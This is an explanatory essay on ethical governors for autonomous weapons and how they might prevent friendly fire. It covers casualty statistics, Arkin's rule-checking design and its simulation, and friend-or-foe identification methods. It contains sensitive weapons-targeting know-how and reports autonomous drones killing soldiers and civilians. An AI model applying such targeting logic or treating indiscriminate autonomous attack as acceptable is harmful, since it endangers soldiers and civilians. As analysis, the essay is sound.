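# Ethical governors and proportionality rules as safeguards against friendly fire by autonomous weapons

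## Friendly fire, autonomous weapons and the idea of a governor

An ethical governor is a software component that sits between a robot's decision system and its weapons. When the decision system proposes an attack, the governor compares the proposal with a set of rules and permits it, changes it or blocks it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed the idea in the late 2000s, mostly as a way to keep armed robots within the laws of war. Friendly fire, also called fratricide, is fire that hits one's own or allied forces by mistake or as a side effect. No army has eliminated it, but a governor that takes account of where friendly forces are might also prevent some of it.

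Friendly fire happens in two ways. In the mistaken-target case, the shooter attacks a friend he takes for an enemy. Suppose an armed robot is guarding a road at night when a lost friendly patrol returns an hour late from the enemy's side. The robot's software classifies the men as enemy infantry, and the robot opens fire. In the bystander case, the target is a genuine enemy, but a friend is within the weapon's effect. Suppose a drone correctly identifies an enemy mortar crew in a farmyard and bombs it while a friendly squad shelters behind the barn, forty metres away. Better target recognition would have saved the patrol but not the squad, because the drone had identified the mortar crew correctly. It lacked either the squad's position or a rule that took that position into account.

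Firing on friendly troops mistaken for the enemy is always an error, but commanders sometimes knowingly accept the risk of hitting friendly troops near a target. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study of friendly fire for the US Congress, recounts how an infantry officer in Vietnam would accept up to 5 percent casualties from his own side's artillery during an assault. He reasoned that losing 5 percent to his own artillery and 5 percent to the enemy was better than losing 15 percent to an enemy the artillery had not suppressed.

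### How common it is

The best-known figures on friendly fire come from the 1991 Gulf War, where it killed 35 of the 148 US service members who died in combat (24 percent) and accounted for 72 of the 467 wounded (15 percent). In *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), the Department of Defense sorted the 28 incidents by type of engagement rather than by cause. Sixteen were ground-to-ground and killed 24 people, nine were air-to-ground and killed 11, and the other three caused no casualties. The department's only finding on causes was that a lack of control measures, such as agreed boundaries and fire lines between units, contributed to some incidents but was not the most significant cause.

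The 24 percent figure shocked people partly because military writers had long used 2 percent as a rule of thumb. The Office of Technology Assessment found that 2 percent was far too low. It gathered the few surveys in which doctors or investigators had traced individual wounds to the weapons that caused them, and compared the original counts with a recount under a narrower US Army definition.

| Survey | Friendly-fire deaths, original count | Friendly-fire deaths, narrower definition |
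|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 16 of 102 (16%) | 13 of 99 (13%) |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 63 of 395 (16%) | 60 of 392 (15%) |
| Bougainville, autopsies only, 1944 | 30 of 99 (30%) | 22 of 91 (24%) |
| Vietnam, autopsies only, 1967–68 | no figure | 51 of 500 (10%) |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 35 of 148 (24%) | no figure |

The Vietnam number is a minimum because investigators counted only wounds from four kinds of weapon that the enemy almost certainly did not have, such as the M16 rifle and the Claymore mine.

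The table does not reliably show a trend, partly because definitions of friendly fire differ. The narrower one, from the Army's training command, covers firing on friends "believing that you are engaging the enemy". Read strictly, it excludes the bystander case, since the shooter there really is engaging the enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment preferred a broad definition that excludes only purely mechanical malfunctions.

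Detection matters at least as much. The Pentagon's first Gulf War count was 11 deaths in six incidents, which would have made the rate about 7 percent. The count rose to 35, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*, after investigators tested for the chemical traces that US munitions leave behind. Earlier wars had no such test. In Vietnam, clerks filed friendly-fire casualties under "accidental self-destruction" or "misadventure", and in any war the people who write the reports may conceal friendly fire to protect their careers.

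The percentage of deaths caused by friendly fire also depends on how many people the enemy kills, and Iraqi forces killed few Americans. If other causes of combat death had killed three times as many, the same 35 friendly fire deaths would have been about 9 percent of the total. The surveys still seem good enough to reject the 2 percent figure and to suggest that friendly fire caused a tenth or more of the deaths in the units they covered. They provide little evidence about whether the problem has grown.

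### What causes it

The US Army classified 58 friendly fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam that involved direct fire (fire at a target the shooter can see). It attributed 45 percent to failures of coordination, 26 percent to misidentification of the target and 19 percent to inexperience, with the rest unknown. These shares are uncertain because, as the Office of Technology Assessment points out, friendly fire usually results from a series of errors. For example, a lost gunner may aim towards friends because he is disoriented, but he will not fire unless he also fails to recognise them, so either error could be counted as the cause.

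For the same reason, the 26 percent is not the share of mistaken-target cases. If a tank strays across a boundary and the neighbouring unit destroys it, believing it to be an enemy, that is a mistaken-target case however the Army classifies it. Knowing where friendly forces are can therefore help even when the fatal error is mistaking a friend for an enemy.

The best evidence for this comes from mock battles. At the National Training Center in California, the Army fits guns with lasers and vehicles with sensors, and records who "kills" whom. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, reviewed 83 battalion-sized battles there and examined 18 cases of friendly fire. Half would not have happened if the crew that fired had known the location of a neighbouring friendly unit. Preventing another third would have required knowing the location of single friendly vehicles, which is harder. In the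 remaining sixth, the friend was so close to the enemy that only an electronic identification device could have told them apart.

Two technologies address these needs. Blue force tracking is a network that reports and displays the positions of friendly units. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is an electronic query that friendly equipment answers with a coded reply. The RAND figures imply that good position data would have addressed five cases in six, which is encouraging for a governor that uses such data. But 18 cases is a small sample, and soldiers behave differently when the shots are lasers. Terrain also matters. Early results from a similar but smaller range in Germany, where hills made orientation easy, suggested that misidentification was the bigger problem.

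About 3.6 percent of artillery missions at the training centre hit friendly forces. Only about a third of the missions hit anything, so roughly one in ten of the missions that hit something hit friendly forces.

The mix of causes also changes with the weapons. In the Second World War, the deadliest incidents involved aircraft bombing their own troops, and most ground-to-ground friendly fire came from artillery whose crews could not see the target. In the Gulf War, an unusually high share was direct fire by crews who could see a vehicle but misidentified it. In *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999), an Army officer working on the problem attributes this to US weapons that could kill at a greater range than their users could tell friend from foe. Twenty-eight of the 35 dead were in vehicles, which makes the engineering problem somewhat easier because a vehicle can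 carry identification equipment more easily than a soldier on foot.

### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a pilot steers it by video, or if the pilot picks the target and the drone flies only the last stretch alone. States have not agreed on a definition, as the UN's disarmament office notes, so counts of such weapons vary by source.

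Public evidence of autonomous weapons being used against people is recent and comes mostly from Ukraine. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched into what the company called "Terminator mode", in which software looked for targets in a set area and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The operators had no video feed or other link to the drones.

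There is little evidence that the test worked. Human pilots later sent other drones to look at the area and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the company inferred that its drones had killed them. The only account comes from the manufacturer, which wants Ukraine to loosen its rules. If the drones attacked whatever they found, then only the choice of area protected Ukrainian troops, and that protection would have failed if a single patrol had strayed into the area. InternetUA similarly notes in *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) that using such drones requires careful planning and risks hitting friendly troops or civilians.

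Better evidence exists for a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station and killed three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. The operators had sent the drone towards the gas station and left the exact choice of target to the software. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes these as probably the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop.

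In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, but it failed to clear a building and blew up near people who were sheltering. On that account, the software failed at flying the drone rather than by misidentifying the civilians, so a governor that had approved an attack on the tanks would not obviously have helped.

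Russia also fields the V2U drone. Ukrainian analysts who took apart captured V2Us found no equipment for operator control, and CSIS adds in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that V2Us in combat have appeared to select targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings. However, the Institute for the Study of War found in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that both armies had problems with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned instead to drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. Small Wars Journal reported that in the summer of 2026 Ukraine's rules still prohibited fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Autonomous weapons are in combat use in late 2026, but the publicly documented cases remain few and mostly experimental.

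### The rules, and a machine to apply them

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, require an attacker to verify targets and take precautions against harming civilians. Their rule of legal proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Because the rule does not count harm to friendly troops, an attack could satisfy it and still kill a friendly squad. Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises the more general difficulty that this body of law treats each attack as the product of a human decision, while nobody can fully predict or explain in advance what a machine-learning system will do.

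Rules of engagement are orders by a military authority on when and how its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law, and commanders revise them often. In the Gulf War, the coalition's air commander issued a daily order that listed the factors for judging an aircraft friendly or hostile, together with the IFF codes for each time and area. Aircraft without a working transponder (the device that answers an IFF query) had to keep to set corridors and altitudes. Such rules protect friendly forces directly, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that overly strict ones could lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire. It illustrated this with a curve, not based on data, in which total losses fall and then rise as precautions tighten. The same reasoning applies to a governor, because each time it blocks an attack on a real enemy, that enemy remains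 free to shoot.

The governor turns such rules into software. It is named after the mechanical governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within limits. Arkin's version has two kinds of rule: a prohibition forbids an attack, and an obligation requires one. The identification threshold matters most for the mistaken-target case. It sets how certain the system must be of a target's identity before it may attack. The proportionality calculation matters most for the bystander case. It searches for a weapon and aim point with acceptable estimated harm. This calculation is not the legal rule of proportionality, and its designer can decide whether friendly soldiers count in it. A human may also be able to override the governor by setting aside its refusal or changing its active rules.

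Part of the hope for such a system is that a robot does not need to protect itself. It can hold its fire until it is certain, at the risk of some hardware, when a soldier who waited that long might be killed. In many friendly-fire incidents in the Gulf War, crews fired quickly although they were in no imminent danger and could have taken longer. This gives the argument some support but also weakens it a little, because if those crews were safe, fear for their lives cannot be the whole explanation. Armies train people to be aggressive, and an army could build the same haste into a machine.

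The other hope is that software can combine more data than a gunner can under stress. People tend to guess what they are looking at and then look for evidence that confirms it. In 1941, this led British aircrews hunting the German battleship *Bismarck* to launch torpedoes at one of their own cruisers. A program could compare position reports, IFF replies and camera images before every shot.

But a governor depends on those data being accurate. In one near miss in the Gulf, radio reports placed all of a neighbouring unit's vehicles behind a group of US tanks. Two of those vehicles then appeared in front of the group, following the path of two Iraqi tanks it had just destroyed. A gunner saw on his thermal sight that the two vehicles had the hot wheels of American fighting vehicles, and called out to hold fire. A governor working from the radio reports alone would have had no basis for blocking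 the shot.

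## How Arkin's ethical governor decides whether a robot may fire

The first full design of an ethical governor came from a small Georgia Institute of Technology project that the US Army Research Office funded from 2006 to 2009. The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), lists two aims. One was to find out what soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public thought about robots that kill. The other was to build into a robot's controller an ethical code based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The project paid for a tenth of Arkin's time, three half-time graduate students and one undergraduate.

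Arkin set out the design in a 117-page technical report in 2007. He described these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the report's summary, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reposted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). Arkin and two students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, then programmed a prototype of the governor and tested it on a simulated drone.

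### What the governor was meant to prevent

Arkin mainly wanted to protect noncombatants. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that robots could come to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and much of his evidence concerns misconduct. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10 percent of soldiers and Marines admitted to mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

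This evidence does not apply well to friendly fire. Soldiers often abuse civilians out of anger, revenge or contempt, and a machine without those emotions might well behave better. But friendly fire is a mistake or a side effect. Being calmer than a soldier would help prevent it only where fear or haste was part of the cause. Otherwise, a machine would need better sensors or more information than a soldier has. Arkin's article mentions friendly casualties, but as a cause of war crimes, because heavy losses lead the survivors to seek revenge.

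The project's survey, which ran online until October 2007, suggests that roboticists did not expect much change in friendly fire either. Respondents as a whole saw saving soldiers' lives as the clearest benefit of military robots and the risk to civilians as the main concern. Roboticists rated friendly fire as neither a strong benefit nor a strong concern. Arkin plausibly takes this to mean that they thought robots would have no effect on it, but a rating near the middle could also mean that they disagreed, or that they expected fewer mistakes by tired gunners and more by software. In any case, the ratings are weak evidence about what robots will do, because they reflect one profession's expectations in 2007.

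### From a proposed attack to a decision

The robot's decision system, which Arkin calls the behavioural controller, turns sensor data into a proposed action ρ, such as releasing a missile at a truck. If ρ is lethal, the governor checks it as the last step before it reaches the weapons. If ρ belongs to the set of permissible lethal actions, the governor lets it through, sometimes with a different weapon or aim point. Otherwise, the governor replaces it with the "null response", and the robot does nothing lethal.

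The governor works regardless of how the controller produced ρ, so engineers could add it to very different robots, including ones that only react to what is in front of them, without planning. This independence is more attractive now than in 2009, because the controller may well be a machine-learning system whose choices nobody can fully explain.

First, the evidence generator converts the proposed action, the sensor data, the limits of the mission area and any intelligence from outside the robot into short true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts these on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the next component reads. The generator recomputes the statements every time the controller proposes an action. If a friendly squad moves close to the target between two proposals, the answer can change, provided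 that someone or something reports the squad. The governor cannot protect a squad that walks into the blast area after the weapon has left the aircraft.

One of these statements is about identity. The perception system gives each possible target a label, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and a certainty, which Arkin writes as a pair (p, λ). Before the operation, mission planners set an identification threshold, τ, for each label. Friendly soldiers are combatants too, so these two labels alone cannot protect them. To prevent friendly fire, a governor needs a label for friends or a separate statement on the blackboard that the target is friendly.

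The governor was to receive outside intelligence through the Global Information Grid, the US military's name at the time for its worldwide data network. This intelligence could include position reports from blue force tracking. The designers had not decided how to combine such reports with the robot's own certainty estimate for a target, though they expected the method to be probabilistic.

The constraint interpreter then compares the statements on the blackboard with the rules. In the prototype it was a logic program written in the programming language Lisp, which the designers intended others to be able to replace with something more sophisticated. If the interpreter rejects the attack, it sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, which sits between the controller and the robot's weapons. The permitter removes the lethal action, and the robot resumes its mission. The robot's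 planning software also receives a list of the rules that blocked the attack, so that the robot or a human commander can try another approach.

### What a rule contains

Each rule is a small record. The prototype's rule on cultural property looks like this:

| Field | What it holds | In the cultural-property rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The source of the rule | Laws of war |
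| Activity | Whether the rule is in use on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A short name | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The rule in ordinary language | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | The condition that triggers the rule | The target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

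Another field assigns the rule to a class, such as discrimination or proportionality, which affects only the order in which the interpreter evaluates the rules. The origin and descriptions let the operator find out why the governor blocked an attack, but do not affect the decision.

In this example the logical form is stricter than the description, because the description protects only the building, while the logical form also protects any enemy soldier near it. Somebody also has to decide how many metres count as "near", and that distance matters a great deal if the same kind of rule is to protect friendly troops.

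The design keeps rules that last from mission to mission, mainly the laws of war, in long-term memory, and the rules of engagement for the current mission in short-term memory. Changing the long-term rules requires "two-key" permission, so that no one person can do it alone. An operator can override a rule by changing its activity field.

The laws of war do not count harm to friendly troops, so a rule against firing near them would have to be a rule of engagement. The armed forces could store it in long-term memory, where Arkin's design has a place for standing rules. If planners had to enter it for each mission instead, a hurried planner could leave it out, and the governor would still run normally.

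### The order of the checks

The checks start only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need to use it, and a human has accepted responsibility. (A companion program, the responsibility advisor, deals with the last of these.) The governor then works through four steps:

1. The certainty about the target must reach the identification threshold. If it falls short, the robot may not fire, but it can try to get a better look.
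2. Every active prohibition must be false. A single true one blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies it as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem and replans.
3. At least one active obligation must be true. The prototype's example is "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If no obligation applies, the robot holds its fire and carries on with the mission.
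4. The proportionality calculation must find a weapon and aim point whose estimated harm is acceptable, given the target's military necessity level.

With F for a prohibition and O for an obligation, the governor reaches the proportionality calculation only if

λ ≥ τ and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ).

The robot holds its fire by default because of the last bracket. If nobody has written an obligation that fits the situation, the bracket is false, and the robot does not attack even a lawful target that it has identified with near certainty. Rules of engagement for human soldiers mostly permit them to fire in certain situations and leave the choice to them, whereas Arkin's governor blocks any attack that the rules allow but do not require.

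This default seems sensible for a machine that nobody fully trusts. When the orders are incomplete or the planners did not foresee the situation, the robot does not use lethal force, which is usually the safer error for any friendly troops it might be targeting. But the default can also get friendly troops killed. If the enemy ambushes a friendly platoon underneath an armed drone whose obligations cover convoys and tanks but not the defence of troops under fire, the drone will keep circling without firing.

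Prohibitions have the opposite default. If nobody has written the relevant prohibition, or the evidence that would trigger it is missing, the first bracket stays false and does not block the attack. For example, a rule modelled on the one for cultural property might block an attack if the target is identified and is near a friendly unit. If the unit's radio is dead, no statement about the unit reaches the blackboard, so the rule does not trigger and the robot can fire.

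A cautious designer could reverse the condition, so that the governor blocks the attack unless the blackboard holds a positive statement that the area is clear of friendly forces. That statement would need to be based on more than an absence of reports, such as a recent position for every friendly unit in the sector. Missing data would then stop the robot from firing, so the governor would block many attacks wherever position reports are patchy, which is likely to include the places with the heaviest fighting.

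Prohibitions also outrank obligations, however urgent the obligation. Many of the project's respondents would probably have approved, since 59 percent of them thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. Because of this ranking, if a friendly-fire rule is written as a prohibition, the mission can never justify the risk, whereas it could if friendly casualties were counted as one harm among others.

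### The cemetery scenario

The designers demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated fixed-wing drone, armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs, flew a set route, looking for enemy soldiers, vehicles and tanks. The rules let it attack only inside two kill zones. The designers set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

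In one of the zones, the drone comes across a muster of enemy soldiers (a group gathered in one place) at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts statements that the target is identified, that it is a muster, that it is inside a kill zone and that it is near a cultural landmark, because the system counts a cemetery as one. That makes the cultural-property prohibition true. The interpreter sends its suppression message, the permitter blocks the attack, and the planning software learns which rule was responsible. The governor never gets as far as checking obligations or estimating harm. (It does in the designers' other published scenario, where the target is a convoy near a hospital and the governor finds an acceptable place to drop a bomb.)

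The cemetery scenario shows that the governor's logic works when the inputs are right. This result was expected, because the simulation included the cemetery as a known landmark and the drone identified the soldiers with confidence. The designers were testing feasibility and did not try to measure how often the governor would make mistakes.

The governor refused because the soldiers were near a landmark, and the funeral played no part in the decision. If they had been burying someone in an open field with no landmark nearby, the prohibition would not have applied and the governor would have gone on to the next step. A governor protects only what its rules mention and its evidence includes, and this will also be true of friendly troops.

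The designers published three of the prototype's active prohibitions, which forbid attacks outside the mission boundaries, on cultural property and on civilian hospitals. None of the three mentions friendly forces, but the boundary rule can help protect them. If commanders keep their own troops out of the kill zones, a robot that cannot attack anything outside those zones is much less likely to hit those troops. But a patrol that strays into the zone loses this protection, as in the Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar.

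### Where friendly forces could enter

Friendly forces appear in two places in the prototype's published algorithms. The robot notifies them when there is a prisoner to take, and the proportionality calculation includes them in its casualty estimate. To reduce friendly fire, a designer could use that estimate, add a prohibition, or feed friendly positions into the identification step.

A prohibition is the simplest rule to write. The designer copies the cultural-property rule and replaces the landmark with a friendly unit. If the distance is set at 200 metres, the rule protects the squad sheltering behind the barn, forty metres from the enemy mortar crew. It can also protect the lost patrol on the road, which the robot has mistaken for the enemy. If the patrol is reporting its position, the robot's target is at zero distance from a friendly unit, so the prohibition applies. A single rule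 could therefore cover both bystanders and mistaken targets, as long as the position data are good.

Such a rule is too rigid. A distance that is safe for a 500-pound bomb is far too large for a machine gun, so the rule should depend on the area the chosen weapon would affect. Friendly troops also need fire support most when the enemy is close to them. The officer in Vietnam who accepted some casualties from his own artillery would have found this governor useless during an assault. Troops who are being overrun have sometimes called for fire on their own position, and a robot with an absolute prohibition would not fire until a human switched the rule off.

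Feeding friendly positions into the identification step is more flexible. Suppose the camera software is 96 percent certain that a vehicle belongs to the enemy, the threshold is 95 percent, and the tracking network shows a friendly vehicle within fifty metres. A sensible method of combining the two would pull the certainty below the threshold, and the robot would look again. An IFF reply could lower the certainty more decisively. This would help the patrol but not the squad, because the mortar crew really is the enemy and better evidence would only confirm it. It also depends on how the robot combines evidence, which the designers left open.

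The casualty count suits the squad's case. It weighs friendly deaths against the importance of the target, so the governor can choose a smaller weapon or a different aim point and still attack, or call off the attack if every option would kill too many friendly troops. That is closer to how commanders think, but it allows a sufficiently important target to justify some friendly deaths, which a prohibition would not. It also doesn't protect the patrol, because a robot that has mistaken friends for the enemy will treat them as the target and count their deaths as success.

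### The assumption of accurate identification

An obvious objection to the governor is that it assumes targets have been identified accurately. Suppose the patrol has no working tracker, and the robot's software labels the men "enemy infantry" with 97 percent certainty. That is above the 95 percent threshold, so they pass the identification step. They are inside the kill zone and nowhere near a hospital or a cemetery, so no prohibition applies. The mission's obligation to attack enemy infantry on that road does apply. The proportionality calculation finds no civilians nearby and picks the weapon most likely to kill the men. The result is friendly fire, even though every part of the governor has worked as designed.

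Arkin and his students called accurate target identification, with a reliable measure of uncertainty, a major assumption of their research. They also described the governor as a forced second opinion on the controller's decision, but it is less independent than that suggests because both rely on the same perception system, and a mistake there affects both. The governor has a basis for identifying a target differently only if it receives information that the controller lacked or did not use, such as a position report from the network.

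Arkin replies that machines should eventually identify targets better than people do. He points to sensors that soldiers do not have, including radar that sees through walls, and to software's ability to combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Machines also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting evidence to a prior guess, which misled the aircrews hunting the *Bismarck*. Arkin cites this habit as a likely factor in the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, in 1988.

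These are more reasons for hope than evidence, and Arkin offers them as expectations about the future "despite the current state of the art". The same article lists better target discrimination among the "daunting problems" that remain, "especially with regard to combatant-noncombatant status". Friend and foe can be even harder to tell apart, since two riflemen from opposing armies may wear similar clothing and carry the same rifle, while a child and a rifleman usually look different. Radar that can penetrate the barn would show people behind it but not which side they are on. For friendly fire, the argument about combining sources is the strongest of these, because friendly forces, unlike civilians or the enemy, can be equipped to report their positions.

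Arkin could also make a more modest reply, because he does not expect robots to behave perfectly on the battlefield, only better than soldiers. That is the right comparison, but the project did not make it for friendly fire. Doing so would require the rates at which human crews and governed robots hit friendly forces in the same type of engagement.

A commander could also raise the certainty threshold for firing, since a robot can wait when a soldier cannot. This helps with doubtful targets, but a mistake the software makes with 99.9 percent certainty will pass almost any threshold that still allows the robot to fight.

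### Whether the laws of war can be written as logic

Another objection is that nobody can fully translate the laws of war into logical rules. The law relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which people apply by judgement, and it has many exceptions. The description of the prototype's hospital rule, for example, follows Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack. But under Article 19, a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts, normally after a warning and a reasonable time to comply. The published version of the rule leaves this out. A programmer could add it, but the robot would then have to judge what counts as a harmful act and how long is reasonable.

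The prototype's logic partly hides this difficulty. Its rules are in propositional logic, which joins complete true-or-false statements with words like AND and NOT but cannot represent the parts of a statement. The rule about prisoners needs only the statement "the target has surrendered". The perception system and the evidence generator have to determine whether a man with one hand raised and a rifle at his feet has surrendered. The rules can look clear-cut because this judgement is made at an earlier stage, where it is harder to inspect.

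In an interview with Robohub, Arkin replied that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". This seems right about some rules, such as staying inside a mission boundary or keeping bombs away from a list of protected buildings, which are mostly a matter of coordinates. Legal proportionality is not explicit in this way, and Arkin himself says only "in many cases". He also lists translating international protocols and battlefield ethics into machine-usable form among the unsolved problems. The objection therefore succeeds against a governor that is supposed to apply all the laws of war. It is much less damaging to one that applies the explicit rules and leaves the rest to people, although such a governor could not be trusted to attack on its own wherever the remaining rules mattered.

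Rules against friendly fire are among the easier ones to codify. A programmer could turn the Gulf War's daily order for coalition aircraft into logical conditions with little interpretation, and a minimum distance from friendly troops is already a number. Commanders can also set these rules themselves and change them if they work badly, which they cannot do with the Geneva Conventions.

Deciding who is a friend remains hard. An allied militia may have no trackers or transponders and may have changed sides only last month. Friendly soldiers may be driving a captured enemy vehicle, or enemy soldiers may be driving a captured friendly one with its tracker still running. An enemy truck that an obligation requires the robot to destroy may be carrying prisoners from the robot's own side. A commander can write a rule for each case, but the robot can apply it only if it has a way to identify the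 people involved.

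## How a weapon identifies friendly forces and learns where they are

A robot has four main ways to tell friends from enemies and locate friends. It can send the target an electronic query (IFF), look up the positions that friendly units have reported (blue force tracking), compare the target's appearance with stored examples, or check its location against boundaries that planners drew before the mission. Any of these can give old or wrong information, or none at all. Missing information is the hardest to handle, because the robot receives no identifying signal from either an enemy or a friend whose radio has failed.

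### IFF

IFF works only if the shooter carries an interrogator, which sends the query, and the friend carries a transponder, which answers it. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes a version for ground vehicles, the Battlefield Combat Identification System. The gunner's laser rangefinder triggers an encrypted query in a narrow beam towards the target. If the target is a friend with a working transponder, the reply lights a lamp in the gunner's sight. Otherwise, a voice message reports the target as unknown. The exchange takes less than a second and works at up to 5.5 kilometres between ground vehicles, or 8 kilometres from the air.

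A governor could require such a query before every shot. Like other evidence about the target's identity, the query could save the lost patrol but not the squad behind the barn. IFF also generally needs a clear line of sight, which the barn may block.

A valid reply is strong evidence that the target is a friend, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence that it is an enemy. The target could be a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken or out of sight behind a ridge. Suppose that 95 percent of friends reply when queried and that enemies and civilians never do. What silence means then depends on who is in the area:

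| 100 contacts | Friends who don't reply | All contacts that don't reply | Enemies as a share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 2.5 | 52.5 | 95% |
| 90 friends, 10 enemies | 4.5 | 14.5 | 69% |
| 50 friends, 20 enemies, 30 civilians | 2.5 | 52.5 | 38% |

In the first row, a governor with a threshold of 95 percent could approve an attack based only on a contact's silence. In the third row, most of the silent contacts are people it must not attack. Air forces use silence as evidence together with other signs. *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014), a US Air War College paper that supports autonomous weapons in some roles, lists missing friendly codes alongside a contact's point of origin, altitude, speed and heading as grounds for labelling an aircraft hostile.

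IFF works almost instantly, but its codes can be out of date. Armies change them often so that the enemy cannot copy them, and a patrol that returns an hour late may still be using the old ones. Frequent changes therefore reduce false replies but cause more missing ones.

A false reply, which engineers call spoofing, makes an enemy look like a friend. The robot then spares someone it should have attacked. This does not directly cause friendly fire, but the enemy may go on to kill friendly troops. Replying also puts the sender at risk, because the transponder in the system above answers in all directions, and Bryant and Smith warn that an enemy could use IFF signals for surveillance. Troops close to the enemy might reasonably switch their transponders off, so many of the friends who don't reply would be where a robot is most likely to be shooting.

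### Blue force tracking

For the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army fitted vehicles with a tracking system made up of a GPS receiver, a satellite antenna and a rugged computer that showed friendly units as icons on a map. A governor would read the same data directly. Unlike IFF, tracking can help prevent both kinds of friendly fire, because it can show that the target is friendly or that friendly forces are near it.

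Its main weakness is delay. Bryant and Smith, drawing on research from the mid-2000s, put the typical lag at several minutes. A later version of the US system cut the delay between satellite updates to ten seconds or less, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2013). A unit walking at 1.5 metres a second can be 15 metres from a position it reported ten seconds ago, and 450 metres from one it reported five minutes ago. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second can be three kilometres from its reported position after five minutes.

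A governor should therefore treat an old report as a circle that grows with time. To be safe, it would need to keep the aim point at least this far from the reported position:

r = d + v(t + s) + e

Here d is the distance within which the weapon is dangerous, v is the fastest the unit could plausibly be moving, t is the age of the report, s is the time until the weapon lands, and e is the error in the reported position. If the weapon is dangerous within 200 metres and lands in 20 seconds, the unit is walking, and the position error is 10 metres, then the safe distance is 255 metres with a ten-second-old report and 690 metres with a five-minute-old one. The older report makes the area in which the robot may not attack about seven times as large. The governor could shrink this area by using the unit's last known direction, although troops who come under fire tend to change direction.

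Friendly forces may be present even if the weapon receives no position report or IFF reply from them. An allied force may use a different network, or soldiers may have left the vehicle carrying their tracker a kilometre away. The second problem was widespread when Bryant and Smith wrote, because the US system then tracked only vehicles. Researchers have since studied systems that track individual soldiers, which would help the squad behind the barn much more.

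Tracking networks can also carry false information. StrategyPage reports that US displays showed roadside bombs that did not exist, and that troops began to lose faith in the system until new software cleared the inaccurate icons. A governor, however, would keep relying on inaccurate icons. If a friendly icon stayed on the network after the unit had left, the governor would go on blocking attacks around it until somebody deleted the icon or its circle grew so large that the governor had to discard the icon.

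### Image recognition

Recognising a target from its image doesn't require friendly forces to carry any equipment, so it is the only one of the four methods that could identify a friend who has strayed across a boundary with a broken radio. Trsek gives the AIM-9X air-to-air missile as an early example and says its seeker uses a database of images to identify an aircraft's type.

However, software that recognises a T-72 tank perfectly still cannot tell whose it is without a marking or some other clue, because Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s. In the Gulf War, the coalition marked its vehicles with fluorescent orange panels and painted chevrons, but Bryant and Smith note that dust and smoke often hid the panels, while rain and fog could mask the infrared-reflective paint. Coalition forces also fitted infrared beacons, including the "Budd Light", which any enemy with the right sensor could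 see.

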